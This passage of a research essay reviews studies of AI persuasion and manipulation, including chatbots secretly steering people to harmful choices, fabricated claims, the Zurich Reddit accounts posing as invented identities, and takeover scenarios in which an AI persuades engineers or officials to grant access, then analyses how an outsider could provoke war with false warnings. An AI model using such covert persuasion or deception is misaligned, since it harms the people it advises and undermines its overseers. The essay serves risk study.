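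Personal information added surprisingly little to the models' persuasiveness. The researchers gave some models each person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on facts such as age, gender and party as well, but no method added more than 1 point. This is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring arguments to each person. But the models had much less information about these people than a companion app might collect over several years.

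Some well-known psychological techniques did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. The AI tended to be more persuasive when it made more claims that a fact-checker could check, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

Many of those claims were false. The fact-checking system rated 81% as accurate overall, but accuracy fell when models were pushed hardest to persuade. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with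 16% in the average condition. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed for more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts making up false ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of this process. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. False claims don't seem to do an AI much harm either. In the later contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt the persuader had lied.

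It is hard to say whether this counts as rational persuasion. The AI gives reasons, and most of them are true. But it makes 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or about one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them.

Before these experiments, research on conspiracy theories had suggested that evidence matters. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI made people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories, and they checked the effect again two months later. Some of the same researchers later found that AI reduced these beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Waldron explains that this suggests the arguments themselves changed people's minds, not any special authority of AI. But in 2026 Costello and other colleagues reported that AI could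 also convince people to believe conspiracy theories, so its ability to persuade doesn't depend on the conclusion being true.

### Why earlier comparisons found a tie

AI did not always beat human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference that could easily be due to chance.

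Results varied a lot around the average. The researchers estimate that about three-quarters of this variation reflected real differences between the studies. They tested whether the model, subject or format explained those differences, and found nothing significant when they tested each factor separately. When they tested the factors together, AI did much better in conversations than in single messages, and better on health topics than on politics.

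But they had only 12 results, and they warn that an analysis with so many factors may be fitting noise. They found, for example, that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe and probably a sign of this problem.

The tie conflicts less with the newer experiments than it seems to. Hölbling and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2025, so the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of the 12 results came from single written messages, most under 200 words. An AI that can write only one short message can't use its speed or deliver much more information than a person can. The slowed-down AI that tied with the debaters was limited in much the same way.

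Not every study has found that conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic AI message on controversial US issues with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive messages that encouraged people to think. Neither alternative was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. The Science study found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, and it was much larger, so it is probably the better guide to whether conversation helps. Both studies found that tailoring makes little difference.

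### Experiments before three elections

People usually have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about individual policies. In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in Nature on experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so the experiments measured open persuasion.

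In an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the effect was about 10 points among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Vargiu and Nai add that it reached double figures in a similar experiment on a proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. Most Americans had presumably heard much more about Trump and Harris than about a state drug proposal.

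According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about 1 in 10 people in Canada and Poland and 1 in 25 in the US reported a change in how they intended to vote. Either share could decide a close election if enough people had such conversations with chatbots, but people may not vote as they say they intend to.

The chatbots were mostly polite and relied on evidence. When the researchers stopped them from using facts, the chatbots became far less persuasive. They were more persuasive when they discussed policies than when they discussed a candidate's personality. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

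### Advisers with a hidden aim

An AI that wanted unwitting helpers would be more likely to give them what looked like friendly advice than to argue openly for its own plan.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 233 people. They asked each person to imagine an ordinary problem, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might have hidden subscription costs or might not exist. People rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

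Some people talked to a neutral version of the AI that tried to help them, and others to a version secretly instructed to steer them toward a particular harmful option. With the manipulative version, people switched to a harmful option in just over 60% of the financial problems. With the neutral version, the rate was either 28% or 36%, because the paper's results and abstract give different figures. In the emotional problems, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative version and 13% with the neutral one. Most people rated the manipulative AI as helpful, though some noticed that it seemed to have motives of its own.

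These are the largest effects in any of the experiments, but they come from the most artificial setting. Nobody spent money or had to live with the result. The products had no brand names, and people knew little about them beyond a short description and what the AI said. The neutral AI's results also suggest that many people weren't very committed to their first choice.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar idea on a larger scale in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), running nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence people's views on a public policy, or their choice between two investment funds or two health supplements. The comparison group read cards that also favored one side, so the AI faced a harder test than a comparison with a neutral chat.

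The AI did best on finance, where it changed people's preferences more than the cards did, and more people then staked some of a small bonus on their choice. On public policy it changed more opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but it did not significantly increase donations. It did worst on health, where one version strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have made it dull on health topics. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because people took them for reviews by other users.

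Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether manipulative tactics made the AI more successful. They gave two versions of the AI the same hidden goal, but told the first to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt and the second not to deceive anyone. In the policy experiments, the first version used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. The first version was often no more successful than the second.

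Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. The AI may have used guilt when people were already resisting, so this doesn't prove that guilt backfires. The researchers used another AI to identify the tactics, and it agreed with human judges only 57% of the time on the hardest cases.

Sabour and colleagues got a similar result. They gave a third group an AI with both the secret instructions and a list of psychological tactics, and it led people to harmful choices about as often as the AI with the instructions alone. In both studies, the hidden goal seems to have mattered more than the tactics. If so, an AI could mislead people with advice that sounds reasonable, and a filter that looks for threats and guilt trips would miss much of it.

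Results from one country may not apply to another. Akbulut and colleagues found that people in India were more likely than people in the UK and US to act on policy and health topics, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. This is another sign that changing people's opinions is partly separate from getting them to act.

### Lasting effects and costly actions

Most of the change in opinion fades. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained in the Science study, and about a third of the effect remained in the US election experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from their contest with experts again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the 2,782 people who answered. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is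 too small to distinguish from zero. They also gave people from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

It is impressive that a 14-minute conversation still had any effect after so long. But an AI that needed loyal supporters for a year could not rely on one conversation and would have to keep talking to them. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last or grow. The fading would not matter if the AI only needed someone to do one thing in the next hour.

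The bigger gap in the evidence is about actions with serious consequences for the person who takes them. It will be hard to fill, because researchers can't ethically test whether an AI could talk people into a crime. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing participants real harm would be indefensible, so they used invented funds and small bonuses.

The results for small actions are a poor guide to actions that involve serious risk or sacrifice. A conversation probably has the most effect on people who are already close to acting, and very few people are close to committing sabotage. An AI that gets 197 extra signatures from 1,000 people might therefore recruit no saboteurs from the same group, even if it is just as persuasive.

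An AI could try to get people to do something risky by starting with smaller requests. One strategy in the petition study escalated people's commitments and raised signing by 20.6 points, one of the better results. But the final request was only for a signature, and it is unknown whether people would keep going as the requests became dangerous. Unwitting helpers might never face that choice, because each task could look harmless to them. The experiments are much more relevant to requests of that kind.

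## Does laboratory persuasion carry over to the world, and could it become superhuman?

In October 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". In experiments, AI now shifts people's opinions more than champion debaters do. Political campaigns and intelligence agencies can use much the same models, so if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life, there should be signs of it by now.

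### The search for real effects

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) quotes Altman's prediction and looks for such signs, but finds few. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this but lost heavily, and Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. A few campaigns also had chatbots canvass voters by text message. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those kept chatting for an hour or more. That is 17 to 34 people per 10,000 contacted.

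The election results are a weak test of whether laboratory persuasion carries over to the world. An AI-generated video is an advertisement, which is very different from a conversation, and polls can be off by four points for many other reasons. The text messages are better evidence because they resemble the experiments, except that nobody paid the voters to reply.

Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on these operations covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Later campaigns, such as the Russian one in Latin America that prompted official denials, have done somewhat better, and the most successful operations may have gone undetected. But if AI were changing the views of millions of people as much as it changes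 those of participants in experiments, the effect would be hard to miss.

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks laboratory persuasion may not carry over to the world mostly because of attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the easy part and says getting someone's attention is much harder. Researchers can pay participants for 15 minutes of attention. The UK AI Security Institute likewise says it is unclear to what extent people will choose to have long political conversations with AI.

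Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, makes a rough estimate of the gap between laboratory and real-world persuasion using four tiers of skill. The tiers are the median person, the median professional at their own job (such as a salesperson making a sale), the best humans (such as Bill Clinton discussing politics in person), and superhuman, which means clearly better than the best humans on several important dimensions. Linch puts AI at or above the professional tier in experiments, but between the median person and the median professional overall, because its visible effects on the world are so small. In a later essay, Linch adds that people in jobs that depend on persuasion seem to use AI about as much as other office workers do, and much less than programmers. One would expect salespeople to use it more if it were already better than most professionals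 at selling.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

A field experiment with 3,160 American voters gives the best evidence on why the gap exists. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a working chatbot and had people use it for a month to get used to it. They then randomly divided the users into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

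Eight weeks of covert argument moved people about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while a single open conversation moved them 0.49 points. The researchers estimate that in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and covert persuasion by 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned. The researchers had picked basic income partly because it is easy to bring up when people talk about work or money. When exposure was still low after five weeks, they added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Most other political subjects would have been harder to raise. Immigration came up in 0.3% of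 conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

But lack of opportunity doesn't explain everything. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as others, but were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues estimate that people reached by the covert arguments moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. A passing mention is probably a weak form of persuasion. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 words from the AI in the open one.

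A smaller test in the same study supports this explanation. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers gave some people's chatbots similar instructions to present social media favorably, then paid everyone to discuss it. The effect was about five times that of the covert arguments about basic income, and more than half of it remained three weeks later. Hidden bias can therefore work reasonably well when people are already discussing the subject.

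A company could try to make up for the lack of openings by having its chatbot raise the subject more often. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and people noticed immediately. Users found even the restrained chatbot in the experiment slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. These reactions may not protect people much in practice, since the differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale and users trusted the biased chatbot about as much as the ordinary one.

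The experiment may understate what a determined AI could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and had used the chatbot for only a month before the persuasion began.

### What a persuaded voter costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign advertising.

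The researchers first recruited people to talk to the chatbot through ads on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 on ads and got 55 conversations, so each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents to run the AI. In their experiments, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points a month or so later. At that rate, persuading one person takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. Offering people $1 to chat reduced the cost per person persuaded to $53, and recruiting from a website for paid survey-takers reduced it to $48.

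Showing someone a video advertisement costs only about 5 cents. But people pay less attention to advertisements at home than in an experiment, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which gives a cost of $100 per persuaded voter, whereas the median would give about $7. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect, although they admit that people who answer surveys for money may be easier to persuade than the general public. The claim that AI is cheaper therefore depends on a very pessimistic assumption about advertisements and an optimistic one about chatbots.

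In the first campaign, running the AI accounted for little more than 1% of the cost, and nearly all the rest went on getting people to talk to it. Cheaper AI would therefore hardly reduce the total, but a model twice as persuasive would need only half as many conversations. The models in this study were from 2024 and early 2025.

Offering people money would not solve the problem of scale either. Even with the offer of $1, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote more than one message to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes.

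Opponents can also use AI. David Broockman, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, guesses in a comment reported by Winsome Marketing that if both sides of an issue used it, the effects would cancel out. The marketing firm objects on its blog that this would favor whichever side is willing to lie. That may be true of some lies, but the model that Hackenburg and colleagues told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than before. A bigger problem is that the effects can cancel out only if both sides reach the same people. They usually will in an election, but someone talking privately with an AI won't hear the opposing case if no opponent knows about the conversation.

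### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who had not agreed to take part in a study. They ran disguised AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and another AI chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content before it went online. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports these results:

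| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that had inferred the poster's age, gender, politics and so on | 18% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on past replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human members of the forum | 3% |

The first version did better than about 99% of the forum's regular members. As in other experiments, personal information made little difference.

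The comparison has several flaws. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analyzed only the 478 that were not later deleted. If posters who had changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, this would have inflated the AI's success rate. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about 1 for every 13 comments. The figure for humans includes hasty one-line replies, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16. A delta also takes little effort to give, and the poster may be conceding only a small point. Nobody checked what the posters thought a week later.

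The AI also lied about who it was. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators released and found that the AI claimed an identity in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%. They used another AI to classify the comments and had people check samples of its work. The results can't show how much of the persuasion came from good arguments and how much came from invented personal stories. The released comments also don't show which version of the AI wrote each one.

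The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the study was important enough to justify doing so and would have been impossible if they had asked permission. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published. The researchers also stopped using the data, according to Research Live, so other scientists probably won't be able to check the figures in the summary.

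Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, since an AI attempting a takeover would not ask for consent either. That is a fair point, but the forum was unusually favorable to persuasion because its members had asked strangers to change their minds and had set aside time to read the replies. The Zurich experiment therefore agrees with the eight-week study better than it seems to. In Zurich, AI did very well with people who wanted to hear arguments, while in the eight-week study it had little effect on people who were asking about something else.

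### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

Today's models may not show what later ones could do. But there may also be a limit to how persuasive anything can be.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. If believing others had usually harmed listeners, evolution would have favored people who ignored what they were told, and human communication would not have lasted. People therefore compare new claims with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier thinks most propaganda, advertising and campaigning fails to convince anyone who wasn't already inclined to agree.

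Mercier's view fits the failure of the text messages and influence operations. It also fits AI's success in experiments, because vigilant people should still accept good arguments, and AI persuades mostly with information. But this vigilance developed for human speakers, who can't produce a factual claim every 23 seconds as AI can, and people in the experiments hardly noticed when the claims were false. People are also vigilant only on average, and some still fall for ordinary swindlers.

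Larger models also bring diminishing returns. In the Science study, ten times as much computing power for training added 1.6 points of persuasion. At that rate, another 8 points would take 100,000 times as much. Training a model specifically to persuade was more effective, so the diminishing returns from scale limit only one way of making models more persuasive.

Human behavior is also noisy, and even a perfect argument can't remove that randomness. Someone who has promised to help may lose their nerve, fall ill or talk to a skeptical sister. The randomness also makes persuasion hard to learn. A system trying to win over a particular general gets only a few attempts and may never find out why they failed, while one looking for a mathematical proof can make a million attempts and know at once when it has succeeded.

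*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay that otherwise argues that AI persuasion is dangerous, raises a related doubt. It suggests that evolution shaped the human mind heavily for persuading other people and hardly at all for mathematics, so AI should surpass humans in mathematics long before it does in persuasion. Recent AI results in mathematics fit that guess.

### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

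Linch expects AI to surpass the best human persuaders in the near future. To do that, it would only have to be substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, and Linch does not imagine it hypnotizing people or winning every argument. Clinton and Zhou were better than most of their rivals, so ordinary human skill is not the limit. But both also held high office, so it is hard to know how much of their success came from skill.

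An AI could become more persuasive through practice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* argues that many methods of persuasion work only after a lot of refinement for a particular kind of person. No human has enough time or data for this, but an AI could learn from millions of conversations. The Science study provides some evidence, since its reply-picking system learned from past conversations and made a small model much more persuasive. But the system learned only from people's opinions just after a chat, and much less feedback exists on how to build a movement or keep someone loyal for years.

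*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI could be superhumanly persuasive without manipulating anyone. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. Binder compares such an AI to a financial dealer who profits by matching buyers with sellers, leaving everyone better off. An AI that knew the needs of millions of people could find many such deals that no human would notice.

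This argument avoids most of Mercier's objection, since vigilant people have no reason to refuse a good offer. But a deal can benefit both sides and harm everybody else. A technician who gets a large, genuine reward for connecting a server has made a good bargain, even if the server later helps an AI take over. This kind of honest persuasion therefore works best when each person's contribution is small and the harm falls on others or comes much later.

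Relationships may also increase an AI's influence. The experiments mostly involved strangers, but a companion or assistant could draw on years of trust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that dangerous persuasion will come from advice that people have learned to rely on. There is little evidence for this so far. In the eight-week study, people who trusted the chatbot moved somewhat further than those who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

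Copies of an AI could also work together. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that an AI could target a leader's allies, constituents and social media as well as the leader. Someone who distrusts one adviser may still give in when a colleague, a newspaper and several voters all seem to agree. The same approach could also create the kind of false expectations that help coups succeed. It depends more on reaching many people than on arguing well. But more people could then compare what they had been told, and the agent that used several invented identities to press a software maintainer still failed.

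These possibilities make it hard to believe that the best human persuaders have reached the limit of persuasion. The arguments for a low ceiling are more convincing when applied to reliability. An AI might have more influence on average than anyone in history and still be unable to count on persuading a particular person.

Altman's prediction hasn't come true so far, at least in Linch's broad sense of persuasion. Most of the December essay predates a November 2026 report by METR, an independent evaluator, on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. If automated research comes first, an AI may have other routes to power before it is a great persuader, though it could also use its research skill to become one.

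### Crowds and well-placed people

Limited attention, distrust and rival messages protect populations much better than they protect some individuals. Bostrom's idea of propaganda that persuades most of another country to disarm would face all three obstacles, as would an AI that tried to win an election or build a mass movement for AI rights from nothing. The evidence suggests that these routes would be slow and expensive, giving other people plenty of time to notice.

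But an engineer who tests an AI talks to it all day as part of the job, and a president who uses an AI adviser has chosen to listen to it and may hear its advice in private. The chatbot in the eight-week study had no opening until someone mentioned money or work, but a programming assistant trying to gain wider access to a company's computers could ask for it during a task that seemed to need it.

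*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI only slightly more persuasive than humans could take over, because controlling a leading AI company's systems would give it so much leverage. It might then need to persuade only dozens of people. This seems more plausible than persuading a whole country, although companies can require several people to approve an important decision.

Noise in how people respond to persuasion matters more when the AI needs particular people. Suppose a plan depends on seven specific officials, and the AI has an independent 90% chance of persuading each one. The chance that all seven agree is about 48% (0.9⁷), and anyone who refuses may warn others. Finding one accomplice among thousands of candidates is much easier. A plan that needs a single trusting patron falls in between, because few people are suitable but the AI may have years to win one over.

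A LessWrong commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* asks what catastrophic thing AI advisers could convince leaders of that human advisers could not. This is a good objection, because leaders have always had clever advisers with their own aims. One difference is that human advisers compete with one another, whereas copies of a single model might advise the president, the cabinet and the opposition. The most dangerous belief they could all encourage is probably that the AI itself is safe to rely on. The commenter expects developers to restrict what their systems say about such questions. That would stop an AI from arguing openly for its own trustworthiness, but people could still come to trust it because its other advice had been good.

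## Can an outsider start a war between two other parties?

Pistono and Yampolskiy did not explain why two governments in a dispute would fight when they could settle. Historians and political scientists have long studied that question. Most of their findings apply to any outsider who wants two other parties to fight, such as a rival state or a group of exiles.

### Catalytic war

In the early nuclear age, American strategists worried that a third party might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Herman Kahn, best known for *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), listed this "catalytic war" among the ways a nuclear war could begin. The third party would set off the war deliberately, for its own reasons, and hope to stay out of the fighting. Kobe (1962) devoted an article to the idea, *A theory of catalytic war*, in the Journal of Conflict Resolution.

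France tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, so more governments might soon be able to carry out an anonymous attack. In the simplest scenario, a third country destroys an American city, and the Americans blame the Soviets and retaliate.

This plan requires the victim to make the most dangerous decision in its history on weak evidence. A Soviet attack meant to win would have used hundreds of weapons at once, so a single explosion would have looked odd. Once both sides had missiles on submarines, which could survive a first strike, neither had to retaliate within minutes. From 1963, a direct line between Moscow and Washington also gave the Soviets a quick way to deny responsibility, although the Americans might not have believed them.

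A small country could also start a fight it couldn't win and rely on a powerful ally to rescue it, which might bring the ally into conflict with the other superpower. This needs much less deception. Some writers on nuclear strategy now use "catalytic" for a related plan, in which a small nuclear state threatens to use its weapons to make a protector step in. South Africa, which secretly built six bombs, planned to reveal them in a crisis to draw in a protector, but it was not trying to start a war between other countries.

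### Why two sides would usually rather settle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both sides know they will lose lives and money. They would do better to agree in advance on whatever the war would eventually decide. A dispute or hatred between two states therefore doesn't fully explain a war. One also has to explain why they couldn't find a deal that both preferred to fighting.

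Suppose states A and B both claim a territory worth 1. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 0.1. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any split that gives it more than 0.5 to war, and B prefers any split that leaves it more than 0.3, which means giving A less than 0.7. Both sides therefore do better with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7, which is called the bargaining range. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

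Now suppose an outsider feeds A false information, perhaps that B's air defenses don't work, and A comes to believe its chance of winning is 0.85. A demands at least 0.75. B knows its defenses work and offers at most 0.7, so no deal is possible. The table shows how this result depends on who believes the lie and how much the war would cost.

| Situation | Least A will accept | Most B will offer | Is a deal possible? |
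|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides put A's chance at 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| A alone believes its chance is 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.7 | No |
| Both sides believe A's chance is 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Yes, but a worse one for B |
| A alone believes 0.85, and war costs each side 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.9 | Yes |

The lie removes the range only if it makes A's estimate exceed B's by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. It must therefore fool A but not B, because if B believed it too, B would surrender instead of fighting. The greater the losses from a war would be, the bigger the lie has to be, so false optimism should be much less likely to start a nuclear war than a border war.

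Fearon's model treats each state as a single rational actor, which real states are not. A ruler may benefit from a war while soldiers die in it and taxpayers pay for it. Fearon considers this very important in practice but leaves it out of the model. This division would help an outsider provoke a war, because a ruler who expects to lose nothing personally has less reason to accept a compromise.

The model also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. They can't easily divide a throne or a holy site, but Fearon points out that states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are problems of commitment. For example, two states could toss a coin for a throne and avoid the damage of a war, if each could trust the other to accept the result.

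### What an outsider could make worse

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. The other is that the states can't trust each other to keep a deal.

Private information gives an outsider the most opportunities to start a war. B could try to correct A's mistake by announcing that its air defenses work, but B would say that even if they didn't. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluff. Three days before the warning, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Each side already has reasons to doubt the other's denials, so an outsider's lie can survive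 them.

States also misjudge each other without outside help. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, an outsider would have had little to add to the misjudgment. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at about even if it attacked at once. These estimates couldn't both be right, because the two sides' chances of winning added up to well over 100%. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it couldn't prove this to Russia without giving away its plans.

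An outsider can start a war with a smaller lie about the other side's determination than about its strength. In the example, both sides agree that A's chance of winning is 0.6. A wants as much as B will give up without a fight, which is 0.7. If an outsider convinces A that a war would cost B 0.2 instead of 0.1, A will demand 0.8, and B will fight. Fearon shows that if A's own costs are not too large, its best choice usually carries some risk of war, though a cautious government might ask for less to be safe.

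The outsider could also lie about its intentions. If it secretly promises to support each side, A might put its chance of winning at 0.75 while B puts its own at 0.55. If each expects to lose 0.1 by fighting, A demands 0.65 and B demands 0.45, which adds up to 1.1 of a prize worth 1. Neither side can easily check the promise, because only the outsider knows whether it will keep it. The lie only works if the outsider has something to offer that both sides want.

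A false warning of attack works differently, because the side that believes it fears losing the advantage of striking first. Suppose that peace gives A 0.6, and that A's chance of winning a war is 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.55 if B does. If war costs each side 0.1, attacking is worth 0.55 to A, while waiting is worth 0.6 if B does nothing and 0.45 if B attacks. A should attack only if it thinks B is more than 1 in 3 likely to attack. If war costs each side 0.3, that threshold rises to about 7 in 10. A single rumor is unlikely to convince a government that the chance is that high, but several apparently independent reports during a crisis might.

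An outsider usually can't create the second of Fearon's reasons, the commitment problem. It typically arises when one state is growing stronger. The weakening state may attack now because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, and the rising state can't credibly promise to remain generous. This can happen even when both states understand the situation perfectly and nobody has deceived them. An outsider can't easily make a country's economy or army grow faster, unless it can supply money or weapons.

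It can exaggerate the growth, though. Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The US secretary of state used the claim at the United Nations. In 2011 the defector admitted he had made it up and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. This is one of the clearest cases of a person outside both governments lying to encourage a war. But the American government was already strongly inclined to invade and had many other reports, most of them also wrong, so it probably would have gone to war without him.

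### The false warning of May 1967

On May 13, 1967, Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel had massed about a dozen brigades on its border with Syria. The report was false. Egypt had a defense pact with Syria, and the next day President Gamal Abdel Nasser began moving troops into the Sinai Peninsula, which borders Israel. He then asked United Nations peacekeepers to leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel attacked on June 5 and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force within hours.

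The false message alone may not explain the war, because Egypt had good reason to doubt it within days but kept sending troops. Nasser sent his chief of staff to Syria to check, and he reported no sign of an Israeli buildup. Israel's prime minister also offered to let the Soviet ambassador inspect the border, but the ambassador declined.

One explanation is that Nasser had already committed himself. Other Arab governments had mocked him for hiding behind the peacekeepers, and withdrawing the troops would have been humiliating. Fearon counts moving troops and making public commitments among the costly signals states use to show they are serious. Such signals are believable because they are hard to reverse. A false report may therefore only need to be believed until a leader makes the first public move.

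The region was also close to war before the message arrived. In April Israel shot down six Syrian fighters in an air battle, and in early May its leaders publicly threatened Syria over guerrilla raids. The report was wrong about the brigades, but it was consistent with those threats.

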